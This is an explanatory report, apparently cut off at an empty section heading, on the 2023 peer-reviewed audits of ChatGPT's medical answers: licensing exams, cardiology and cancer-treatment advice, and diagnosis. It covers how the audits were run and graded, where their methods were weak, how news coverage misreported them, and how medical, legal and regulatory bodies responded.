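# How early peer-reviewed chatbot audits shaped professional and regulatory responses

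## What the 2023 audits were and how their influence can be traced

In 2023 doctors, lawyers and academics published hundreds of tests of ChatGPT and similar chatbots, while medical associations, hospitals, courts, universities, journals and governments wrote their first rules for these systems. A rule that came out after a test may have been based on it, or may have been prompted by something else, such as a lawsuit, a privacy complaint or the rule-writers' own attempts to use the chatbot. In that case, the rule would probably have been the same without any tests.

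### The chatbots of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people had tried it within days, according to Communications of the ACM. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free research preview, built on a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations for it to imitate. They also ranked alternative answers, and the company used the rankings to build a scoring model that steered the chatbot towards answers people would prefer. This training did not check answers against the facts. OpenAI admitted that this stage had "no source of truth" and that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". A fluent output that is false or has no basis, such as an invented court case or journal article,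 is usually called a hallucination.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, at first to paying subscribers (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts it around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On the company's internal factuality tests, it scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5, though it still hallucinated. A tester's results in spring 2023 could therefore depend a good deal on whether they had a paid subscription.

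Neither model searched the web by default. ChatGPT composed its answers from patterns in its training text, which stopped at a fixed date (mostly September 2021 for GPT-4). As a result, when cardiologists asked ChatGPT about inclisiran, a cholesterol drug that US regulators approved in December 2021, the answers suggested that the drug was not on the market.

Answers also varied. OpenAI warned at release that rewording a question slightly, or just asking it again, could turn a wrong answer into a right one. An auditor who asks a question only once therefore sees one of several possible answers and cannot tell how much they vary.

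The last difficulty was that the product changed without notice. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime, and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 mostly left out the reasoning, cut its average answer from 638 characters to about 4, and called nearly every number composite. That answer scores about 50% on such a test without any arithmetic, so the drop does not show that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. The cause hardly matters to anyone relying on a published score, though, because the March figure no longer described the June product.

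Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI offered programmers dated versions of each model. Testers using the public website got whichever version was running that day. Companies could also withdraw products. *AI for scientific integrity* notes that OpenAI withdrew its own tool for recognising AI-written text in July 2023 because of low accuracy.

Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but models still change without announcement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

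### What counts as an audit

In this report, an audit of a chatbot or related tool is a structured test by people outside the company that makes it, with set inputs and a stated way of judging the outputs. Related tools include the detectors that some universities used to catch AI-written essays, which Liang and colleagues studied in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023).

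Some auditing specialists define "audit" more narrowly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) says that academics and journalists have exposed weaknesses in AI systems, but that such work is "not conventionally considered audits". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would require formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines an audit more loosely as any systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process, which journalists and non-profits can carry out if the audited organisation has not hired them. The 2023 tests meet this looser definition, but the stricter ones point to a real limit. A doctor with a web browser saw only the outputs, could not inspect the training data or keep the version from changing, and had no pass mark agreed in advance.

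*Appropriateness of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Recommendations* (Sarraju, Bruemmer and colleagues, 2023), the source of the inclisiran example, clearly illustrates the usual steps. The team wrote 25 questions about preventing heart disease, based on clinical guidelines and their own practice. In December 2022 they put each question to ChatGPT three times and recorded the replies. One experienced clinician then graded each set of three replies as appropriate, inappropriate or, if the replies were inconsistent, unreliable. The clinician graded 21 of the 25 sets appropriate, for a score of 84%.

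Each of those steps involves a choice that can change the score. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested the chatbot on sample questions from the three-part US medical licensing exam and took more precautions. They posed each question in three formats and opened a new chat every time, so that earlier exchanges could not affect later answers. Two physicians graded the outputs without seeing each other's marks, and a third settled the 21 items they could not agree on. Even so, the result depended heavily on how indeterminate answers were scored. On the open-ended version of the exam's first part, ChatGPT got 75.0% if the graders excluded those answers and 45.4% if they included them, against a pass mark of about 60%.

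Other audits judged chatbots against human work. For example, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) compared physician and chatbot answers to 195 questions from a social media forum.

### What peer review checks

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to other specialists, who judge whether the method suits the question and whether the results support the conclusions. They seldom repeat the test. With a chatbot they often could not have, because the company might have changed the model before the manuscript reached them. Publication was quick for medicine but slow compared with how fast the product changed. Sarraju and colleagues published their paper on 3 February 2023, and GPT-4 appeared less than six weeks later.

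Peer review also did not ensure that readers could tell what the auditors had tested. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) examined 137 studies from an October 2023 literature search and found that only one fully described the model version. By late 2023, Huo, Cacciamani and Collins (2023) were already calling for common standards, in *Reporting standards for the use of large language model-linked chatbots*. Small errors also got through review. Kung and colleagues state that 350 exam questions remained after screening, but their counts for the three parts add up to 343.

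The phrase "peer-reviewed audit" also covers different kinds of text. The Cleveland Clinic's *ChatGPT performs better than expected in responding to basic cardiology queries* mentions that the heart-advice audit was a research letter, a short format with little room to describe methods. The detector study first appeared in April 2023 as a preprint, before peer review. The journal version followed on 10 July, and the publisher's press release, carried in Scimex's *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*, called it a "peer-reviewed opinion paper". A university that acted on the study in May was relying on the preprint. Kung and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT had drawn attention "in the past three weeks", which places their draft in December 2022, well before its publication on 9 February.

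These distinctions also affect the statistics on audits. Huo and colleagues excluded opinion pieces and studies that journals published as correspondence, and their 137 studies do not include the heart-advice letter.

### The bodies that responded, and the force of their texts

The American Medical Association's press release *AMA to develop recommendations for augmented intelligence* reports a vote by its House of Delegates, the association's policy-making assembly, at the June 2023 annual meeting. The delegates agreed to develop principles on AI-generated medical advice and to work with the federal government to protect patients from false or misleading advice. An association policy like this commits the association and hardly anyone else, so no doctor could lose a licence for ignoring the vote.

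An ethics opinion, such as the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, explains how existing rules of professional conduct apply to something new. Its interpretation of those binding rules is advisory, but a disciplinary body may well follow it. A hospital policy binds the hospital's staff. Many hospitals keep their policies internal, so these are the hardest texts to trace.

Court orders bind the people before the court. A judge may punish particular lawyers, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case about invented precedents. A judge may also set a condition for everyone who files, as Judge Brantley Starr in Texas did in May 2023 when he required lawyers to certify how they had handled AI-drafted text. Journals and universities can similarly bind people who want to publish or graduate. *Nature*, for instance, announced in January 2023 that it would not accept an LLM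 as an author.

Agency guidance explains how a public body interprets the law or what practice it recommends. The World Health Organization's January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models (LLMs that also handle images and other data) is purely a recommendation. Regulations and statutes have the force of law. The US health department's May 2024 rule against discrimination in health care is a regulation, and California's AB 3030 of September 2024, on AI-generated messages to patients, is a statute.

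Where a text's sources are likely to appear also depends on the type of text. Health guidance usually includes a reference list. US agencies explain a regulation in a long preamble and answer public comments there. Statutes don't cite their sources, so evidence of what influenced legislators has to come from committee analyses, hearings and earlier drafts. A missing citation is therefore much weaker evidence of no influence in a statute than in a set of guidelines.

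### Grading the evidence of influence

The link between an audit and a rule can be graded by what the documents show:

- Cited: the drafters name the audit as a source in the rule or guidance.
- Cited second-hand: they name a news item or summary that reports the audit.
- Matched without citation: the rule repeats an audit's finding or remedy, but the drafters name no source for it.
- No trace: nothing in the rule or its drafting record connects it to an audit.

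"Matched without citation" needs the most care, because a vague warning matches almost anything. The American Medical Association's press release states that ChatGPT and similar products "have known issues and are not error free", and it cites no study. Dozens of audits had reached that conclusion, but OpenAI had published the same warning on the day it released ChatGPT. A match is useful evidence of influence only when it involves a particular figure, an unusual remedy, or a type of error that one audit had described and OpenAI had not.

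The first of two further checks on every grade is whether the audit came before the passage it may have influenced. This means comparing the date of the audit's earliest public version, including preprints, with the date the drafters settled the passage, which can be long before the rule took effect. The US health department proposed its May 2024 rule in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so no chatbot audit can have prompted the proposal, although one might still have shaped the final wording.

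The other check is whether something else could have caused the rule. Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, mainly on privacy grounds. Courts could draw on lawyers' own filings. If a scandal, lawsuit or privacy concern would explain a rule by itself, a matching audit is weak evidence of influence, and only a citation or something in the drafting record can support the claim that the audit contributed.

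A citation alone does not show what effect an audit had. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use research, distinguished between research that directly decides a policy, research that gradually changes how people think about a problem, and research that officials cite to support a choice they have already made.

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) warns that such categories blur in practice and that officials probably cannot say exactly how they used a study. Weiss expected direct effects to be rare and mostly confined to "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions" (quoted in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*). The four grades fit her distinction only loosely. A footnote may record the reason for a rule, or it may have been added to support a decision already made. The best way to tell is to check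 whether the provision was in the draft before the footnote was. Research that changed how people thought may leave no footnote at all, so the grades will tend to understate its influence.

Most of the audits named here were published in the first half of 2023, around the same time as journal rules, association votes and court orders. The regulation and the statute came a year or more later.

| Date | Audits and systems | Rules and official responses |
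|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Sarraju and colleagues run their 25 questions | |
| 24 January 2023 | | *Nature* rules out LLMs as authors |
| 3 February 2023 | Sarraju and colleagues publish the heart-advice audit | |
| 9 February 2023 | Kung and colleagues publish the licensing-exam audit | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 31 March 2023 | | Italy's data protection authority announces its order against ChatGPT |
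| April 2023 | Liang and colleagues post the detector study as a preprint | |
| 28 April 2023 | Ayers and colleagues publish the patient-question study | |
| 30 May 2023 | | Judge Starr requires certificates about AI-drafted filings |
| June 2023 | | American Medical Association delegates vote to develop principles |
| 22 June 2023 | | The court in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctions the lawyers |
| 10 July 2023 | The detector study appears in a journal | |
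| July 2023 | Chen and colleagues report changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | |
| July 2023 | OpenAI withdraws its own AI-text detector | |
| Late 2023 | Huo and colleagues call for reporting standards | |
| 18 January 2024 | | World Health Organization issues guidance on large multimodal models |
| 6 May 2024 | | US health department publishes its final anti-discrimination rule |
| 29 July 2024 | | American Bar Association issues Formal Opinion 512 |
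| 28 September 2024 | | California's governor signs AB 3030 |

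## How the medical audits were run and what they found

Most medical audits in 2023 put written questions to a chatbot and had clinicians grade the replies. *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies from 2022 and 2023, 84 of which tested question answering. Of the models tested, 53.2% were GPT-3.5 and 26.6% were GPT-4. The auditors differed in where they got their questions, what they compared the replies with, and how much error they allowed before failing a reply. These choices strongly influenced whether a chatbot looked ready for the clinic or dangerous.

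### Licensing exams

An exam gives the auditor ready-made questions, an answer key and a pass mark. Kung and colleagues started with 376 sample questions that the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) released in June 2022, too late for GPT-3.5 to have been trained on them, and removed those with images. The exam has three parts. Students usually take Step 1 after two years of medical school and Step 2CK in their fourth year, and doctors take Step 3 during postgraduate training.

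The team used three question formats: an open-ended version without the answer choices, the original multiple-choice question, and the multiple-choice question with a request for reasons. Candidates see only the original Multiple-choice version. On that version, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three Steps when the graders left out indeterminate answers, and 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7% when they included them. Across all formats and Steps, six of the nine scores were above the approximate pass mark of 60% without the indeterminate answers, and only one of the nine was above it with them.

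The graders also checked whether ChatGPT's explanations fitted its answers, and found that they did in 94.6% of outputs. When the team asked ChatGPT to justify its answers, the explanations fitted 99.1% of right answers and 85.1% of wrong ones, so a wrong answer usually came with a coherent case for it. Kung and colleagues considered this consistency promising for teaching and recommended studying the chatbot with real students. They also reported that clinicians at AnsibleHealth, an online lung clinic to which some of the team belonged, were already trying ChatGPT on insurance appeals and plain-language versions of radiology reports.

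Staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam, re-examined Kung's results. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) point out that the real exam marks a missing answer as wrong. By that rule, ChatGPT had failed all three Steps in Kung's data. They also quote an earlier version of Kung's paper, which put ChatGPT "comfortably within the passing range"; the journal version has it approaching that range. They noticed, too, that Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, had reported a Step 1 score of 64.4%, apparently on the same public questions for which Kung's team reported 36.1%.

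Yaneva and colleagues then ran the test themselves in February and March 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 all 377 sample questions three times and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the right option and no other. The scores were 61% to 64% on Step 1, 68% to 72% on Step 2CK and 58% to 64% on Step 3. (Their abstract mentions one Step 3 run below 60%, but their table has two.) GPT-3.5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 76 questions, a fifth of the total. They concluded that the results were consistent with passing Steps 1 and 2CK. They could conclude less about Step 3 because the sample questions were easier than the real exam and left out its simulated patients.

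On the examiners' own later evidence, the claim that "ChatGPT passed" was roughly right for two of the exam's three parts, but it was poorly supported when newspapers first printed it. On 10 February, the day after Kung's paper appeared, USMLE (2023) said there was "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass. The argument was out of date within months. *Performance of GPT-4o and o1-Pro on United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment-style items* gives GPT-4 an average of 86% on USMLE questions.

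### Expert grading of common questions

An exam score is weak evidence of what a patient would read after typing in a question at home. Sarraju and colleagues tested that more directly with their 25 questions on heart disease prevention, such as how to lower cholesterol or whether to take aspirin. Three clinicians graded the replies without an answer key, judging a set of three replies appropriate if it was consistent and broadly similar to what they might have recommended. Only one clinician graded each set, so the study did not measure how often they would have disagreed.

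Each reviewer graded the replies twice, first as text for a hospital's public website and then as a draft answer to a patient's message, which a clinician would check before sending. The grades were identical for all 25 questions, although the website text might call for a stricter standard because nobody would check it.

Besides the outdated reply on inclisiran, ChatGPT failed on three questions. In two answers about exercise, it firmly recommended both cardiovascular activity and weightlifting, which could harm some patients. In the third, about an LDL cholesterol level of 200 mg/dL, it didn't mention familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that a cardiologist would want to rule out at that level. These replies would have been acceptable for many readers, but they failed because a clinician could think of a patient for whom they were wrong or incomplete.

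A question failed if any of its three replies was inappropriate, and one question failed because of a single reply. The paper's rules are unclear on this, because reviewers were supposed to grade inconsistent replies "unreliable", but no question received that grade. The overall score would have been the same with either grade.

Sarraju and colleagues suggested that such a chatbot might help educate patients and draft replies to messages, but noted that OpenAI had not meant it for medical use. They recommended repeating the audit with several reviewers and a formal grading system. According to *Large language models to develop evidence-based strategies*, expert clinicians gave a later model, ChatGPT-4o, a broader task in 2025 and rated its prevention advice comprehensive on 15 of 20 points.

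### Comparison with a treatment guideline

Grading against a written guideline relies less on personal judgement. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's advice with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. (This is a different Chen from the one who tracked changes in GPT-4.) The study's method deserves a detailed look because it produced the widely repeated figure of "one third".

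The team began with 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer, some of which specified how far the disease had spread. They put each description into four differently worded questions, making 104 prompts. One wording asked for a recommended treatment "according to NCCN". The others asked for a recommended treatment without naming a source, asked how to treat the disease, or simply asked what the treatment was. No prompt included an example of a good answer. The team entered the prompts through the ChatGPT website, recorded the model version (GPT-3.5-turbo-0301), and analysed the results between 2 and 14 March 2023. They used the 2021 guidelines because the model's training text ended in September of that year.

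Oncologists then answered five questions about each reply:

1. How many treatments did it recommend?
2. How many of them agreed with the guidelines?
3. If only some agreed, how many were correct in their entirety?
4. How many were hallucinated, meaning that they were not part of any recommended treatment?
5. Had any of the hallucinated treatments entered the guidelines since 2021?

The standard did not require a reply to list every option in the guidelines, and a treatment agreed with them if it was one of those options. Partly correct advice, however, counted as a departure. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *ChatGPT Shows Limited Ability to Recommend Guidelines-Based Cancer Treatments* (2023) gives the example of recommending surgery alone for a locally advanced breast cancer, without mentioning another type of treatment, although surgery may well be part of the right plan.

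Three of four board-certified oncologists scored each reply, and the majority decided the score. If all three differed, the fourth, who had not seen the reply, decided. The three were unanimous on 322 of the 520 scores (61.9%). Most disagreements arose over unclear replies, such as when ChatGPT listed several treatments without specifying which to combine. The team thought the oncologists might also have interpreted the guidelines differently.

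ChatGPT recommended at least one treatment in 102 of the 104 replies. According to the paper, all 102 included a treatment that agreed with the guidelines, but 35 (34.3%) also included at least one that did not. Thirteen of the 104 replies (12.5%) contained a hallucinated treatment, typically a local treatment for a cancer that had already spread, or a targeted drug or immunotherapy that the guidelines did not recommend. None of these treatments had become standard since 2021, so an outdated benchmark does not explain the errors.

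The wording of the prompt made a difference. Five of the 26 replies departed from the guidelines when the prompt named NCCN, compared with eight to eleven for each of the other wordings. The bare question about "the treatment" produced six replies with hallucinations, and the NCCN wording produced one. The groups are small, so the exact gaps mean little, but all four wordings got the same scores on every criterion for only nine of the 26 cancer descriptions. The type of cancer also seems to have mattered. Two of 20 replies on breast cancer departed from the guidelines, compared with seven of 12 on small cell lung cancer.

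Chen and colleagues advised clinicians to tell patients that chatbots are not a reliable source of treatment information. They also wrote that developers have some responsibility not to distribute harmful technology. They worried most about answers that mixed right and wrong treatments, because one wrong treatment among several right ones is hard even for an expert to spot.

The audits measured agreement with the guidelines in different ways. *Capacity of ChatGPT to Identify Guideline-Based Treatments for Advanced Solid Tumors* (Schulte, 2023) used guidelines from the same network for 51 diagnoses, but calculated the ratio of the drugs ChatGPT listed to those the guidelines suggested. A short list of correct drugs scores poorly on that measure, though it scores well on Chen's.

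### Questions written by physicians

*Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023) covered more of medicine than the guidelines for three cancers. The researchers invited 59 physicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to write questions in their own fields, and 33 from 17 specialties did. Almost all of them wrote six: three with a yes-or-no or right-or-wrong answer and three that called for a description or a list. The researchers asked them to choose questions with clear, uncontroversial answers that had not changed since the start of 2021, and not to test the questions on the chatbot first. Two senior authors added 44 questions on melanoma and immunotherapy and 60 on common conditions, for a total of 284.

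One researcher entered all the questions into GPT-3.5 in new chats, with an instruction to be specific and to use any applicable guidelines. The physicians then graded the answers to their own questions, from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct) for accuracy and from 1 to 3 for completeness. The 33 physicians knew the subjects they were grading, but each answer to their 180 questions had only one grader. The two senior authors both graded the answers to the other 104 questions, and their agreement on accuracy was good.

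The median accuracy over all 284 answers was 5.5. The mean was lower, at 4.8, because of answers the paper called "spectacularly and surprisingly wrong". Among the 180 specialist questions, physicians rated 39.4% of answers completely correct and 8.3% completely incorrect. One answer put a melanoma at stage IA when it was IB. Another, on oral antibiotics for MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, listed drugs that do not come in oral form and omitted one of the most important oral drugs. That answer got a 3 for accuracy, meaning about equally right and wrong. Answers to questions the physicians had rated as hard scored slightly lower than answers to easy ones, but the difference could have been chance.

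The team repeated 34 of the 36 specialist questions whose answers had scored 2 or lower, 8 to 17 days after first asking them. Twenty-six answers improved, seven stayed the same and one got worse, and the median score rose from 2 to 4. On 9 January, for instance, ChatGPT recommended at least a year of two anti-clotting drugs after a certain kind of stroke, and the neurologist gave the answer a 1. On 20 January it suggested 90 days, and the neurologist gave it a 6.

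Goodman and colleagues thought that updates to the model and feedback from users might explain the improvement. It could also have a simpler explanation, because they re-asked only the questions that had received the worst answers. If a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the worst will tend to be better the second time even if the model hasn't changed. Yaneva's team found this kind of variation when answers to one exam question in five switched between right and wrong across three runs. Re-asking some of the questions that had received good answers would have shown how many answers got worse.

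Their comparison with GPT-4 is more convincing because they put all 44 melanoma and immunotherapy questions to the newer model after 90 days, regardless of each question's first score. The mean score rose from 5.2 to 5.7.

The paper described the chatbot as promising but advised against using the current version to spread medical knowledge. It also advised doctors and patients to check the chatbot's information against trusted sources. The journal published the paper in October 2023, but *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, a preprint with the 180 specialist questions, had been public since February.

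### Diagnosis of hard published cases

Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, tested GPT-4 on *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching cases that most doctors would find difficult. In each case, an expert reasons towards a diagnosis that pathologists have already confirmed. Researchers have used these cases to test diagnostic software since the 1950s.

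The team wrote a standard prompt using seven cases from 2023. They pasted in cases from 2021 and 2022, each cut off just before the expert's discussion, and asked for a list of possible diagnoses in order of probability. They left out ten of 80 cases, four because they were not diagnostic puzzles and six because they were too long. Two of the three researchers scored the lists independently, and the third settled disagreements. Scores ran from 5, if the exact diagnosis was on the list, to 0, if nothing was close. For example, a list that began with Lyme disease of the heart earned a 4 when the correct diagnosis was a *Listeria* infection of the heart muscle. The two scorers agreed on 46 of the 70 cases.

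GPT-4's first choice was correct in 27 cases (39%), and its list, which averaged nine entries, included the correct diagnosis in 45 (64%). The paper compares this with a 2022 study in which two older diagnosis programs had found the correct diagnosis in 58% to 68% of such cases, though with a cruder measure. On the five-point scale, GPT-4 averaged 4.2, against 3.8 for an earlier version of one of those programs. That is a modest advantage at best, and no doctors attempted the same cases. Some of the 2021 cases were published before GPT-4's training cut-off, so they may have been in its training data. However, the protocol sometimes left out diagnostic information, which probably lowered the score.

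Kanjee and colleagues called the technology a "promising adjunct" to human thinking and recommended tests on real patients' data once privacy problems were solved. Their scoring method suits that role because it didn't penalize wrong suggestions, and a doctor who wants ideas can ignore eight wrong ones to get one right one. In the cancer audit, a single wrong treatment among several right ones made the whole reply count as bad.

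| Audit | Model and time of test | Standard for a good answer | Treatment of errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues | GPT-3.5, December 2022 | Exam answer key | About 40% of answers can be wrong | 36.1% to 75.0%, depending on Step, format and scoring |
| Sarraju and colleagues | ChatGPT, December 2022 | What the reviewing clinician might recommend | One bad reply in three fails the question | 21 of 25 questions appropriate |
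| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2021 NCCN guidelines | One wrong treatment marks the reply | 35 of 102 replies contained a departure |
| Goodman and colleagues | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | The questioner's own expertise | Partial credit on a six-point scale | Median 5.5 out of 6 |
| Kanjee and colleagues | GPT-4, spring 2023 | Confirmed diagnosis | Wrong entries on the list cost nothing | 39% as first choice, 64% on the list |

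### Why the headlines disagreed

*JAMA Oncology* published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Top Searched Queries About Cancer* on 24 August 2023, the same day as the cancer treatment audit. A team led by the urologist Abdo Kabarriti tested ChatGPT 3.5, as the treatment audit had, and three other chatbots. The team reported good-quality information and no misinformation in 100 replies.

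Both results can be right because the teams asked different kinds of questions. Kabarriti's team used popular Google searches, such as "breast cancer signs", which mostly call for general explanations. Chen's team asked how to treat particular cancers. The replies to the popular searches also scored a median of only 20% on a scale for how well they helped readers to act, and replies that recommend very little are less likely to recommend the wrong thing. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* likewise reports 96.9% accuracy on a list of common cancer myths, a task very different from choosing a treatment.

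Even a single set of replies can support a favorable or an unfavorable headline. Of Chen's 104 replies, 98% contained at least one treatment from the guidelines, 63.5% contained only treatments from the guidelines, and 12.5% contained a hallucination. The first figure is relevant to someone asking whether the model has learned oncology, but the other two matter to a patient who can't tell which of the listed treatments is wrong.

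An exam score is closer to the first kind of figure, because it averages over many questions and a candidate can pass with about four answers in ten wrong. Danielle Bitterman, who led the cancer treatment audit, suggested another reason to Winstead in *Can Artificial Intelligence–Driven Chatbots Correctly Answer Questions about Cancer?*, saying that chatbots may do better on exam questions than on the questions patients ask. That is plausible but does not seem to hold in general. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas*, a later test on tumours of the pituitary gland, ChatGPT correctly answered 47.4% of question-bank items and 71.7% of questions from patients. The tolerance for error probably explains more of the disagreement than the difficulty of the questions does.

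News reports then omitted most of these distinctions. In *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?*, Lubell told the American Medical Association's readers that ChatGPT had proved it could pass the exam, although she also quoted an association official who called the exam just one metric. Scimex's *Move over Dr Google* gave both cancer studies a favourable headline but included the warning from Chen's team below it.

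The one-third figure was reported less accurately. The discussion section of Chen's paper itself changes it from a third of replies to a third of treatments, which is a different and probably much higher rate of error. Healio's *Chatbot recommendations often differ from cancer treatment guidelines* (2023) went further and reported that 34.3% of recommendations did not appear in the guidelines at all. CURE's *ChatGPT often fails to recommend correct cancer treatments*, written for patients, reported that ChatGPT failed to give the correct recommendation about a third of the time, although nearly every reply had included an acceptable one. Allegretto, in *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?*, told radiologists that "over three-fifths" of the treatments departed from the guidelines, apparently mistaking the share of replies that fully agreed with the guidelines for the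 share that did not.

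## How sound the audits were

Many of the original papers reported too little for readers to judge their results. Huo and colleagues searched three medical databases on 27 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and screened 7,752 records to find their 137 studies of chatbot health advice. Nearly all of these tested ChatGPT. Only 54 (39.4%) gave the date the researchers asked their questions, and 37 (27.0%) did not explain where the questions came from. In 89 studies (65.0%), the researchers judged the replies by their own opinion without citing a source, while 21 relied at least partly on clinical guidelines.

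These figures reflect what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. A team might have hidden the chatbot's name from its graders without reporting it. Huo's team did not rate the quality of the studies because nobody had validated a good tool for that. The counts are also a little rough. Some of the yes and no totals add up to 139, and the list includes both Goodman's paper on physicians' questions and the preprint that preceded it, so one project is counted twice.

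Errors of that size hardly matter, but the finding that only one study fully described its model version needs explaining, because the standard was strict. According to a footnote, 59 of the studies did say whether they had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chen's cancer audit, which is on the list, gave an exact version number but seems to get no credit for it.

### How each fault affects a result

If a team reports only that it used "ChatGPT", readers cannot tell whether the score is for GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4, and even the model number does not identify the exact version. A date would help narrow it down, but most of the studies gave none.

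The wording of a question matters too, as Chen's cancer audit showed, yet Huo and colleagues found only three studies that described testing their prompts beforehand. If a team used a single wording, readers can't tell how much that wording affected the score.

Asking each question only once does little harm to an average over many questions, because lucky and unlucky replies tend to cancel out. It does much more harm to a claim about a particular answer. If a chatbot's reply to a certain question is dangerous one time in ten, a team that asks once has a 90% chance of missing the danger, and a team that asks three times has a 73% chance. The team would have to ask 29 times to bring that chance below 5%. Huo's team counted three studies, including Goodman's, that repeated their prompts as a check before publication.

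Later auditors have not done much better. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded LLM replies, nearly all from 2024 and the first seven months of 2025. Eight of the studies assessed whether repeated replies agreed.

The graders are another source of error. Someone who knows that a chatbot wrote a reply may mark it harshly, or generously if they hope the tool will work. Readers can't correct for this bias because its direction is hard to predict. Sixteen of Huo's 137 studies mentioned blinding, and none mentioned randomizing the order of the replies. This may be partly because few studies had a second chatbot to compare, and there is no reason to hide the source from graders when all the replies come from the same one. Google's Bard, the next most common chatbot after ChatGPT,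 appears in only 11 of the studies.

Small panels make the problem worse, because one lenient grader can decide the score. Of the 71 studies that Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed, 22 had one or two graders and 25 had three to five. In 51 studies, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. Only 12 studies had graders assess whether a reply could do harm, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

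An error rate also means little without something to compare it with. If ChatGPT answers one question in six poorly, that is alarming for a patient who would otherwise have asked a cardiologist, but perhaps reassuring for one who would have relied on a search engine or a relative. Ayers and colleagues compared the chatbot with physicians and blinded their graders. The studies by Sarraju, Chen, Goodman and Kanjee included no doctors' answers to the same questions.

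Exam questions let auditors compare a model with a human pass mark, but the model may simply be recalling an answer if the question and answer were in its training text. Kung's team avoided this by using new questions. The risk remains with older question banks, and outsiders usually can't check because most companies do not publish their training data. This affects a good part of the literature. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (2024) counts 53 studies out of 142 that relied on test questions and 80 that relied on expert grading. Leaked questions mostly push scores up, however, so a failed exam is still informative.

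Even test questions that a model has never seen are simpler than clinical work, because they are short, contain the necessary facts and have one right answer. In *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, published in final form in JAMA in 2024, Bedi, Liu and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested LLMs on data from real patient care. Only 5% of the 519 studies did so, according to *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*, a summary by the medical AI company OpenEvidence. Almost 45% assessed medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% assessed diagnosis. Inside Precision Medicine repeats an earlier comparison of such tests to certifying a car as roadworthy with a multiple-choice questionnaire.

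Privacy probably explains part of this, since doctors could not simply paste patients' records into a public website. But Bedi and colleagues also found few tests of administrative tasks such as assigning billing codes. A hospital might well try these tasks first, because mistakes are less likely to injure anyone.

Most audits did not involve real users. Clinicians typed clear questions and read the whole replies. A patient might leave out the symptom that matters, stop reading after the first paragraph, or ask a follow-up question that makes the chatbot's answers less cautious. The review *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (2025) describes six studies that assessed chatbots directly. Five used sets of questions or written cases, and only one tested people, by comparing clinicians' answers before and after they consulted ChatGPT. Leaving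 out users could bias the results in either direction, because people also notice silly answers and ignore them.

### Testing the developer interface

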